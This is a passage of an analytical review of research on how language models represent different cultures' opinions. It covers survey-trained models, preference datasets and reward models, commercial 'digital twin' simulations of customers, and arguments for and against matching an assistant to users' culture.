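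The study also set the temperature to 0, so a model whose internal probabilities matched the real shares of answers would still print the most probable option for everybody. The low scores therefore don't prove that the models had lost the minority answers. However, the untrained models gave more varied answers on the same test at the same temperature, so training did change something.

The evidence for the paper's warning about marginalised Nigerians is weaker. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, training on all 14 countries lowered the match in three models, one of them only slightly, and raised it in the other three. When Zhang, Xu and Zhang left the United States and Australia out of the training data, the match fell in all six models. If Western answers were crowding out Nigerian ones, one would expect it to rise.

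### Does training on whole distributions avoid flattening?

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared the variety in models' answers with the variety in real people's answers, a check that *Aligned but Flattened* lacks. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries, including hints about their values, and asked them to answer six questions as those people. The main measure of variety is the standard deviation of the model's answers within a country, divided by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the real ones, and 0 means the model gives the same answer for every respondent.

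Part of the study follows one family of models from Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, and then through Ziaei's own training on survey data.

| Stage | Exact matches | Spread kept, five WEIRD countries | Spread kept, seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After general preference training (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
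| After DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss in variation happened before the model was trained on survey data. The base model's answers varied slightly more than people's real answers, by the same amount in WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries. Training on example answers then cut the variation by a third in the WEIRD countries and by nearly two-thirds in the others. Survey training raised accuracy by eight points but reduced the variation somewhat further. For Nigeria, the final model's answers had 11% of the real variation.

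The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because always giving each country's most common answer would match 63.2% of people without predicting any variation within a country.

Raising the temperature to 1, so that the model's answers follow its own probabilities, changed only 3.7% of the final model's answers and barely affected the overall spread. The minority answers had therefore disappeared from this model's probabilities. Training on individual examples doesn't always reduce the spread this much. When Ziaei trained a smaller Qwen model to copy people's survey answers, its spread fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

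Ziaei also tried using a reward to preserve disagreement. The Qwen model produced answers and earned more for those that were common among people in the same country. The spread collapsed to 0.21 because of the same arithmetic as in the religious services example. If people split 60/40, a model that answers in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, while one that always gives the majority answer earns 0.60. A reward based on the whole distribution can therefore still teach the model to give only the most common answer.

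The loss that Suh's and Cao's teams used does not have this flaw, because it is lowest when the model predicts 60/40. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, is also lowest at the true shares, so in principle even training on individual answers should recover them, provided that the sample is large and representative and nobody judges the result by its top answer alone. Ziaei suggests that cross-entropy pulls predictions towards an average answer, but that is a property of squared error.

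Results from SubPOP support the idea that the choice of target matters. Suh's team compared its models with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines several models trained on the writing of different communities. Modular Pluralism picked the wrong top answer on OpinionQA 55.6% of the time, down from 72.7% with ordinary prompting. But it predicted the share of people choosing each answer poorly. Its predicted shares were 0.285 away from the real ones, much further than an equal split among the options would have been.

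Training on whole distributions of answers should largely prevent a model from understating disagreement within a group, but it has done less to preserve differences between groups. In Cao's study, predictions for different countries were more alike than the real answers, both before and after training. Training made the base version of Llama 3 slightly more sensitive to the country and the chat version less sensitive. Such a model could show about the right amount of disagreement among Kenyans and still make Kenya's answers too similar to Egypt's.

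### Correcting one group can hurt another

A developer with a small budget might train a model only on the groups whose answers it matches least. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, tried this with Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from China. The researchers compared each model's answers about the importance of God with those of 63 groups of Americans, Slovaks and Chinese people, defined by age, sex and education. They then trained each model on the most common answers that its five worst-matched groups gave to non-religious questions. Each model took less than 15 minutes to train.

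Before training, the five groups Bielik matched worst were all young and middle-aged Americans. Training reduced its distance from all five, by an average of 16.8%, but made its answers for Chinese groups 50.2% worse on average. Afterwards, the five groups it matched worst were all older Chinese people. An overall test on the 58 groups outside the training set found no significant change, because improvements for Slovaks offset much of the harm to Chinese groups.

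The five groups whose answers Qwen matched worst were all Chinese, and training on their answers made the match worse for four of them. The average distance rose by 13.9%. The distance for Americans, who were not in the training data, fell by 13.5%.

The researchers conclude that Bielik learned something about how Americans answer questions in general, and that Qwen may be too small or too resistant to change to learn the same about Chinese people. A simpler explanation fits both results. On the 10-point scale, the average answer is 6.7 for Americans, 6.4 for Slovaks and 2.8 for Chinese people. Both models seem to have learned to predict higher numbers for every population, which makes their predictions more accurate for religious populations but less accurate for secular ones. If so, Bielik's improvement has little to do with knowledge of American culture. The evaluation uses only one question,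 so it can't distinguish between the two explanations, but testing the models on a question that Americans tend to answer with low numbers could.

The method also differs from Suh's and Cao's in two ways that may have made the side effects worse. It trained the model on the most common answer to each question instead of the share of people who gave each answer, and on one country at a time. When a batch of training data contains answers from both Americans and Chinese people, the model can't reduce its loss by shifting its predictions for everyone in the same direction.

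### Ratings from many countries

Developers can train a model on survey data to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, but they usually use preference data to change how an assistant talks to people. Two public datasets record which chatbot responses people in different countries prefer.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with language models and rated the responses. The researchers steered them towards values and controversial subjects. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later project that reuses the data, each participant also described their own values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. The participants come from 75 countries, but 600 of them belong to two samples designed to represent Britain and the United States, which leaves an average of about a dozen people for each of the other countries. All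 the participants spoke English, which is unusual in many places.

Community Alignment is larger but covers fewer places. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected it at Meta.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
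| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |

Unlike PRISM, where only one person rated each prompt, Community Alignment has judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same responses. But none of its five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

The bigger difference is in the responses that people compare. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that mentions their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, both groups have to choose among those, and their ratings can't show that they want different things.

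To find out how common this is, the Meta team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with replies chosen to be more traditional, more secular, more concerned with security, more concerned with self-expression, or balanced. Preferences varied widely in every country, and the average was close to balanced. The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English replies were almost all secular and self-expressive and covered the preferences of only 41% of people. On average, a set of four ordinary replies from the same model included a traditional one just 15% of the time.

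As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", instead of generating them separately. The share of sets of four that included a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included a reply stressing security or survival rose from 30% to 53%.

The team then trained models to prefer each kind of value, using prompts from PRISM. After fine-tuning on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, the trained models beat their earlier versions only about as often as expected by chance. With the more varied replies, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. This fits the finding by Bhatia's team that preference training changes values only when the paired answers differ in values.

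GPT-4o, instead of people, chose the preferred replies in these training experiments and judged the results. The experiments therefore show that PRISM's replies offer too little choice between these values. Its human ratings may still contain cultural information, because people may differ in other preferences, such as how direct or cautious a reply should be.

### Do reward models predict each group's choices?

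Developers often train a reward model on preference data to stand in for human raters. If the model can predict what people in Brazil would choose, a developer could use it to train an assistant for Brazil.

Accuracy so far is modest. *PALMs* (2026) describes a system that predicts preferences using written reasoning about a person's values, personality and moral views. Without training on this task, it predicted 68.7% of Brazilian participants' choices in PRISM, compared with 63.5% for Google's Gemini. For Indian participants, the figures were 64.2% and 59.3%. Choosing at random between two replies would be right half the time. Some of the errors must come from the raters, since the same person may not make the same choice twice.

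Data quickly runs short when building a separate reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds such models from PRISM data for seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It keeps 15% of each country's participants for testing, so the models must predict the choices of new people to score well. It also tests the models on GlobalOpinionQA by treating each survey option as a reply and checking whether the models give higher rewards to the options that more people in the country chose. This test is demanding because it is hard to infer a person's views on immigration from their preference for polite or detailed replies.

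Existing reward models don't seem to specialise much by group. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared several of them with the opinions of different social groups in OpinionQA and PRISM. How well a reward model matched a group depended much more on the model than on the group, and a model that matched one group well tended to match the others well too.

Cao's control revealed the same pattern in survey forecasts. People in most countries probably prefer a clear, relevant reply to a confused one, so a reward model that has learned only this preference will predict many Brazilian choices correctly. Swapping the country or the personal profile in the input would show how much of the 68.7% depends on information specific to Brazilians.

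## Simulated customers and audiences

Several companies already use simulated people to make predictions, which they sell, of how real people will react to a product, price or advertisement. Their clients are mostly firms that would otherwise pay for surveys and focus groups. Two American startups, Simile and Aaru, show the main ways to build the simulations.

### Twins and assembled crowds

Simile builds digital twins, which are simulated respondents that each draw on data about one real person. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, described the process in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a venture capital firm's podcast:

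1. A client names a population it wants to understand, such as a pharmacy chain's customers.
2. Simile finds real people from that population through partners such as the polling company Gallup, and might have 15 minutes with each. Some of its questions are ordinary survey items. Others invite people to tell the story of their life.
3. Simile uses the answers to build an agent that responds as that person would.
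4. The client puts new questions to the agents through a website.

The pharmacy company CVS used 400,000 AI twins to study why patients don't take their medicine, according to *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Simile charges partly by the number of agents, and its investors valued it at $2 billion in July 2026.

Aaru starts from records instead of interviews. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reports that Aaru collects data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records. It gives each agent an age, an income, a postcode and other traits, so that thousands of agents together resemble a population. It then trains and checks its models against outcomes such as election results and sales. Aaru has not disclosed how the models work.

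A researcher can check a twin by asking it and its human counterpart the same question and comparing their answers. An assembled agent apparently has no human counterpart, so researchers can check only the totals across a group of agents.

### The study of 1,052 Americans

Simile grew out of an experiment reported in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. It used a script that sociologists wrote for another project and added its own follow-up questions. GPT-4o then read each person's full transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

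People don't always repeat their own answers, and the researchers did not expect a twin to match someone better than that person matches themselves. Their main score is therefore

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the twin matches}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

The 85% score is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. People repeated 81.25% of their answers and the twins matched 68.85%, so the score is 0.6885 / 0.8125, or about 0.85. The twins got about 31 in 100 answers wrong.

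In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper, using Claude Opus 5.5 and leaving out 27 survey questions that were too similar to the interview. They also added a simple baseline to compare the scores against, which gives everybody the most common answer to each question. The last column of the table divides each result by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated.

| What the prediction uses | Answers matched | Normalised |
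|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

A program given no information about the individual already scores 0.75. Demographic data barely raise that score, while the interview closes half the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, and the interview plus survey answers close two-thirds. This is a real improvement, but a smaller one than "85%" or "92%" suggests.

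The twins also achieved this on questions fairly close to the information they were given. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The twins with survey data also had the person's answers to the rest of the same survey. Someone's views on abortion are a strong clue to their views on premarital sex, but probably a much weaker one to which mouthwash they would buy.

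Park and two other authors co-founded Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it, but they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. The paper states that nobody has used or will use the interviews commercially. The newspaper reports that Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people, so either the company ran a second set of interviews or the article confuses its work with the study. In either case, the 85% figure applies to the Stanford twins, not to the product CVS bought.

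### Twins on unfamiliar questions

The largest independent test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from Columbia University. The researchers took people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background, and gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 to make a digital twin. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies on subjects such as luxury goods, privacy, news and hiring by algorithm. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the studies had 164 outcomes.

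Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

| What the model knows about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
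| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from two and a half hours of questions were not statistically more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. Their correlation with people's real answers was higher, but it was still 0.197, so they accounted for about 4% of the differences between people on a typical outcome. Human answers are noisy, so even a perfect twin's correlation would be below 1, but not as low as 0.197.

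The two measures can diverge because twins may rank people correctly but get their ratings wrong. Suppose two people of similar background rate a product 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both rate it 3, while full twins might rate it 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but a company could identify the keener customer only from the second pair.

A company may only need the average answer to be right, not each individual's. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. On an evenly split yes/no question, where the standard deviation is 0.5, that is about 18 percentage points. Peng and colleagues compare this error to that of estimating the average by asking ten people.

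The twins probably did so much better at Stanford partly because of the model, but how close the questions were to the data behind the twins seems to matter more. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports errors of about 2 points on familiar questions and up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. But Gallup, Simile's partner, describes a similar pattern after interviewing about 1,000 members of its American panel and making agents based on them. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) calls the early results close enough to justify more work, particularly on questions near the interview topics, but gives no figures.

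New products are unfamiliar, so the Columbia result is probably the better guide to what a client will get. Adding agents won't fix a bias they all share, and Morris and his co-authors found that increasing the number from 500 to 5,000 barely helped.

The Pew Research Center's test of digital twins, published in September 2026, was also unfavourable. The twins estimated American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). A marketing department that relied on them could identify customer segments that don't exist.

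In the revised Stanford paper, the average correlation between real participants' attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. Among simulations given only demographics, it was 0.57, so the simulated conservatives and liberals were far more predictable than real ones. Giving the simulations interviews and survey answers lowered the correlation to 0.38. It also raised the spread of their answers from 70% to 87% of the human spread, undoing over half of the flattening.

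### Does simulation need its own model?

Park argues on the podcast that the big AI labs are building the wrong kind of model for simulating people. They train models to be rational and to excel at problems with objectively right answers, but people are often irrational, and their answers to questions of taste differ without any of them being right. He therefore expects general models to keep improving at mathematics without getting better at imitating shoppers, and says that their ability to simulate people has more or less plateaued. Simile is training a separate model to capture the differences between people, partly on the results of randomised experiments and pricing studies, but still uses general models to plan research.

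The evidence for a plateau is fairly good. Given interviews with people, GPT-4o matched 68.9% of their answers in 2024, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched 69.4% in 2026 on a slightly different set of questions. When given only demographics, Opus also gave less varied answers than GPT-4o. Peng's team tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, and none beat GPT-4.1. These results fit Ziaei's finding that post-training removes much of a base model's variety.

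It is much less clear whether a separate model does better. Park's team trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' own interviews and answers. Across eight measures of distortion, the trained model closed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic simulations and real people, compared with 53.5% for prompted Opus. But its training had included the same kinds of task, and in games played for money it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. In tests by Peng's team, Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour, did worse than GPT-4.1.

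*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) more directly compares a specialised model small enough to run on a laptop with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which were given a few examples first. The scores are total variation distances, so lower is better.

| Task | Specialised model | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys of the kind it trained on | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
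| New questions | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

The small model tied on familiar surveys and did worse on new questions, which are the ones clients would pay for. It got the direction of differences between groups right slightly more often than either version of Claude. So Park seems to be right that general models aren't improving much as imitations of people, but that doesn't mean a model trained on human data will beat them. Simile's own model may, but there seems to be no published comparison.

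### What people would pay

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which someone would still buy. Market researchers often estimate it with conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in features and price. A simple model of those choices gives each product a score

$$U = \beta x - \alpha p, \qquad \text{willingness to pay for the feature} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

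where *x* is 1 if the product has the feature and 0 if not, *p* is the price, *β* is the feature's appeal and *α* is how much each extra dollar puts people off. If *β* is 2 and *α* is 0.5, people would pay $4 for the feature. Simulated shoppers who dislike high prices twice as much would pay only $2, even if they like the feature exactly as much as real shoppers do.

Published results are mixed. *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026) summarises work by Brand and colleagues in which agreement between models' estimates and people's ranged from 64% to 90%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that models in that line of research could estimate willingness to pay after fine-tuning on data about the same product category. It also mentions a study in which models reduced the survey data needed for conjoint analysis by 25% to 80%. Both uses still need data from real customers, but from fewer of them.

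*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1-mini's simulated consumers with people on several kinds of task. The correlation was 0.86 for product pricing and 0.59 to 0.69 for questions about how much people would pay or accept. It fell to 0.34 to 0.50 for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The paper attributes this to the model being more logical than people.

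That weakness matters in retail because a label that says "was $80, now $50" works by anchoring. The Columbia twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a slightly worse version of a product (a decoy) makes the better version more popular. Simulated customers may therefore be useless for judging whether a discount label or a decoy will work, even if they predict that sales fall as the price rises.

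The most favourable product study is *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), which uses 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, each with 150 to 400 people. Models asked directly for a numerical rating tend to bunch their answers together, so in this study the model replies in its own words and a program converts the reply to a rating by comparing its meaning with reference statements. The simulated results closely matched the human ones. However, the surveys all came from one corporation and covered a familiar kind of product, and a less familiar one would be a harder test. They also recorded what people said they intended to buy, not what they bought.

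### Saying and doing

A simulation that predicts survey answers perfectly will also reproduce the errors people make about themselves. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh told Roytburg that "people lie", and gave an example from the consulting firm EY, which surveyed 3,600 people in 30 countries about wealth. In that survey, 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. According to Koh, only 20% to 30% do. Aaru reran the survey without seeing the results, and about 40% of its agents said they would.

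If those figures are right, Aaru missed the behaviour by 10 to 20 points and the human survey missed it by more than 50. But Aaru's 40% was 42 points away from what people said, so it failed badly as a simulation of the survey. A client needs to know whether it is buying a prediction of behaviour or of survey answers. This is also a single question that the company chose to publicise, and if the low retention rate appears in industry reports, it could have been in the model's training data.

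Aaru's other prominent example is its simulation of New York City's mayoral primary, which came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Roytburg doesn't specify which count, or whether Aaru published the forecast beforehand. One close forecast is weak evidence without a list of all the company's forecasts. Aaru also invites prospective clients to provide an old survey and see whether it can reproduce the results, which is a better test if those results were never public. Peng's team found that twins showed a strong default effect (a preference for the preselected option) in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, presumably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

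Simile tries to solve the problem by collecting behavioural data as well as opinions. Park also thinks that life stories help connect what people say with what they do, but his own study gives reason to doubt this. Participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins built from interviews had the same error, compared with 0.29 for twins built from interviews and survey answers, and 0.27 for simulations given only demographics. If anything, the twins built from more data were worse at predicting who would be generous.

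On the podcast, Park summarised the study as predicting people's "behaviors" 85% as accurately as people replicate their own, but that figure is for survey answers. In the games played for money, two hours of conversation did not improve the predictions. Splitting a sum with a stranger is unlike most shopping, but the evidence on shopping isn't encouraging either. *Computational KJ-Ho* reports that the best model tested on OPeRA, a dataset of people shopping online, reproduced only 22% of their behaviour.

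Aaru's purchase records show what people bought rather than what they say they would buy, but they cover only the options available at the time. A drink that hasn't been sold yet has no purchase history, so the model has to extrapolate from similar drinks.

### What an error of 0.15 allows

Simile's head of product says its responses are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI* (2026) points out that these are the company's own figures. The press reports don't define accuracy, but Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile measures total variation distance and regards anything below about 0.15 as quite strong evidence for a decision. If the company's "accuracy" is one minus that distance, its 85% is that threshold and is unrelated to the 85% from the Stanford study.

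Suppose a drinks company must choose between launching a tea and a lemonade, and 57% of its customers would prefer the tea. The twins predict 43%. The distance is 0.14, which passes, so the company launches the lemonade.

With two options, the distance is the gap between the true share and the predicted one. An error of up to 0.15 can therefore reverse the result whenever the real winner has less than 65%, a lead of under 30 points. A program that always predicts 50/50 would pass in all of those cases. If opinion is evenly split, a poll of seven randomly chosen people would be off by about 0.15 on average. On a question with five equally popular answers, matching that accuracy would take about 28 people, so the threshold is somewhat stricter there.

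The simplest baseline in the European study assigns every group the national figure and is off by only 0.056. That baseline needs a real national survey, which a client may not have. Still, meeting a standard nearly three times as loose can't show that a simulation captures how particular groups differ.

Simile could reply that clients mostly compare ideas with each other, but this works only if the twins' errors are similar for each idea. If 30% of customers would buy one product and 24% another, and the twins predict 44% and 38%, both forecasts are 14 points too high but the ranking is correct. The Columbia twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A bank choosing between a new app and a better telephone line could easily get the wrong answer from such twins, because they may overrate the app.

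Gallup will not use simulated responses for its published estimates of public opinion, though it sees possible uses in testing questionnaires and exploring ideas before a real survey. A firm facing a close decision could also use simulated responses for this early work, then test the two best options with a few hundred actual customers.

### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is about Americans. The Stanford interviews and surveys were in English, and the researchers leave open whether the method works as well in other languages and cultures. The tests by Columbia, Pew, Verasight and Gallup also used American respondents. Yet Simile quotes satisfied executives at Suntory, a Japanese drinks group, and Banco Itaú, a Brazilian bank, and says it has data from a few million people around the world. Neither Simile nor Aaru appears to have published accuracy figures by country.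 Aaru's result from EY's 30-country survey is a single percentage pooled across countries.

Academic work has begun to fill the gap, mostly in Europe. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, the specialised European model had a distance of 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.056 for the national figure, which ignores group differences. The specialised model therefore improved on the national figure by about one percentage point. *Synthetic Personalities* tests digital twins of individual people in Germany, using a type of long-running panel that few countries have, which asks each person more than 900 questions in a single year.

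Twins might carry less of a Western slant than country prompts do, because information from the people themselves seems to replace some of the model's assumptions about them. In the revised Stanford study, interviews and survey answers shrank the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the gap between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. The Columbia twins, however, were more accurate for richer and better-educated Americans.

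But when that information has little to do with the question, the model falls back on its defaults. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Columbia twins' answers differed by 0.175 from the same model's answers without personal information, and by 0.252 from the answers of the people they represented. When the twin of an American falls back on these defaults, its opinions are still roughly American. The twin of a shopkeeper in Surabaya would probably shift toward American opinions too, and its answers would look just as confident.

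Someone could test this by repeating the Stanford study in Indonesia or Nigeria, in local languages, using the most common answer as the baseline. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of questions. At that rate, paying a thousand people would cost $60,000, which Simile could afford after raising $200 million in July.

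## Whether a model should match its users' culture

Even if a model could perfectly predict what Indonesians prefer, someone would still have to decide whether local opinion should shape an assistant's answer to an Indonesian. Survey data can only inform that decision.

### Why match at all

One reason for a model to match its users' culture is fairness. Users who share a model's default values get suitable answers without effort, while others have to explain themselves first. *The Culture Within* (2026) measures this gap in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. With no cultural information in the prompt, the models' answers fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than the norms of other countries. Naming the country raised the share of fitting answers by 14.5 to 22.8 points overall, and also stating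 a relevant value added another 8.4 to 13.0 points.

A user in Nairobi can get much of what a user in Sydney gets by default if she knows how to describe herself in the prompt. An opponent of matching could argue that companies should make it easier for people to describe themselves, so that the model doesn't have to guess. But users who don't describe themselves would still get the model's default, which is currently Anglophone.

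Matching might also make advice more useful. A father in Cairo whose son has come out as gay faces different risks from a father in Stockholm, and a good adviser would consider those risks whatever she thought of homosexuality. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested whether a model does this. He rewrote 55 World Values Survey questions as requests for advice and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4, first without a country and then with a line naming each of 12 countries in turn. The same model then judged where each reply fell on the original survey scale. Naming the country left the score unchanged in 75% of 545 comparisons. Only 3.5% of replies deferred to the user's culture or values.

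But those scores mostly measure which side the advice takes. A reply telling the Egyptian father to support his son and be careful whom he tells would get the same score as one telling the Swedish father to support his son openly. A universalist would call this pair of replies ideal, because the advice fits each father's circumstances and gives the son's interests equal weight in both places. A pluralist might still object that the advice relies on the model's definition of support. Much of the disagreement about matching seems to be about values, since hardly anyone defends advice that ignores the user's situation.

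The third reason is that a few products now reach people everywhere. Mihalcea and colleagues worry that a handful of very large models could erase whole bodies of cultural knowledge. Anthropic writes in the constitution meant to guide Claude's behaviour that a model which talks to so many people could make their views more alike by nudging them towards its own. The autocomplete experiment, in which Indian writers' essays became more like American ones, gives this worry some support.

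But matching could homogenise people too. If every assistant in Indonesia leaned towards average Indonesian opinion, Indonesians who disagree with their neighbours would be nudged towards that average. Opinion within each country might become less varied, even though countries would still differ from one another.

### The average is not the person asking

In interviews for *Against Marrying a Stranger* (2018), a study of matchmaking technology in Saudi Arabia, some participants supported family involvement in choosing a spouse, and others wanted to find a partner outside their family's control. One divorced woman felt custom had kept her from getting to know her husband well enough. A model that matched average Saudi opinion might recommend that custom to her.

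Defenders of matching can reply that nationality is still informative. In a European study, Wightman and colleagues found that how well models matched people differed more between Swedes and Bulgarians than between groups defined by any single social or demographic factor. That makes country a reasonable first guess when a model has no other information about a user. It is less clear that the guess helps with everyday requests, since Zhang and colleagues at Meta found large differences of preference within each of five countries, and the dimensions of the cultural map did not explain the differences between those countries.

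A first guess is harmless only if the model drops it once the user says something more specific. *Whose Norms?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models do this. In the examples of model reasoning it examines, models let a personal preference override a cultural norm mainly when little was at stake or the preference was mutual. They stuck more closely to the norm when a scenario involved respect, ritual or family obligation. The examples don't show how often this happens, but a user may most need the model to listen to her when family obligation is involved.

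A user's language is a poorer guide to their culture than their country is. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that models' answers for different Arab countries varied less when the questions were in Arabic instead of English. The differences shrank by 33.5% when the models answered as observers and by 15.7% when they took on a persona. A Tunisian and a Saudi who both write in Arabic could therefore get advice for a generic Arab user instead of advice suited to their own countries.

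Averages also raise the problem of minorities. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a way to make the choice explicit. Developers assemble a jury of *n* people, estimate how satisfied each of them would be with a reply (*s₁* for the first person, *s₂* for the second and so on), and combine the scores:

$$\text{combined score} = \left(\frac{s_1^{1-\alpha} + s_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + s_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

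The number *α* sets how much weight the formula gives the least satisfied jurors. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 with nine jurors and 0.1 with the tenth, while another scores 0.7 with all ten. With *α* = 0, the formula is a plain average and the first reply wins, 0.82 to 0.70. With *α* = 2, the second wins, 0.70 to 0.50. As *α* grows without limit, the result depends only on the least satisfied juror.

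This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it gives no way to decide which minorities deserve protection. The unhappy juror might be a Dalit woman, from the bottom of the Indian caste order, or a man who resents a reply that treats her as his equal. To distinguish between them, developers need a principle that doesn't come from counting preferences, and human rights are the usual candidate.

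### When local opinion conflicts with human rights

Matching users' culture can conflict with protecting human rights. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. Few advocates of matching would want an assistant's advice to reflect the Tajik figure. They usually propose customisation within limits, and companies already set some. In the *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models, OpenAI calls human safety and human rights paramount to its mission.

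In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tried to measure whether models with more culturally varied answers also violate human rights principles more often. They gave the World Values Survey to five models and compared the answers with those of people in each country. Three language models then checked each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters from Southeast Asia (ASEAN), the Arab states and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three flagged it as violating any article.

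The table's second column shows how closely a model's ranking of countries, from most to least similar to its own answers, follows their classification as Western. Zero means no relationship. The other columns show the percentage of answers counted as violations.

| Model | Link with being Western | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
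| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The paper's headline finding is that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures are percentage points, and they hold only in comparison with GPT-4. Compared with GPT-3.5, which the paper calls the most WEIRD of the five models, Qwen's violation rate was 0.1 points higher and BLOOM's was 1.7 points higher. The average violation rate of the two less Western models was 1.3 points higher than that of the other three under the Universal Declaration, but 1.4 points lower under the ASEAN charter. Results from five models are very thin evidence of a trade-off. GPT-4 did best under every charter, perhaps because OpenAI had put more work into its safety training,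 which need not depend on how Western the model is.

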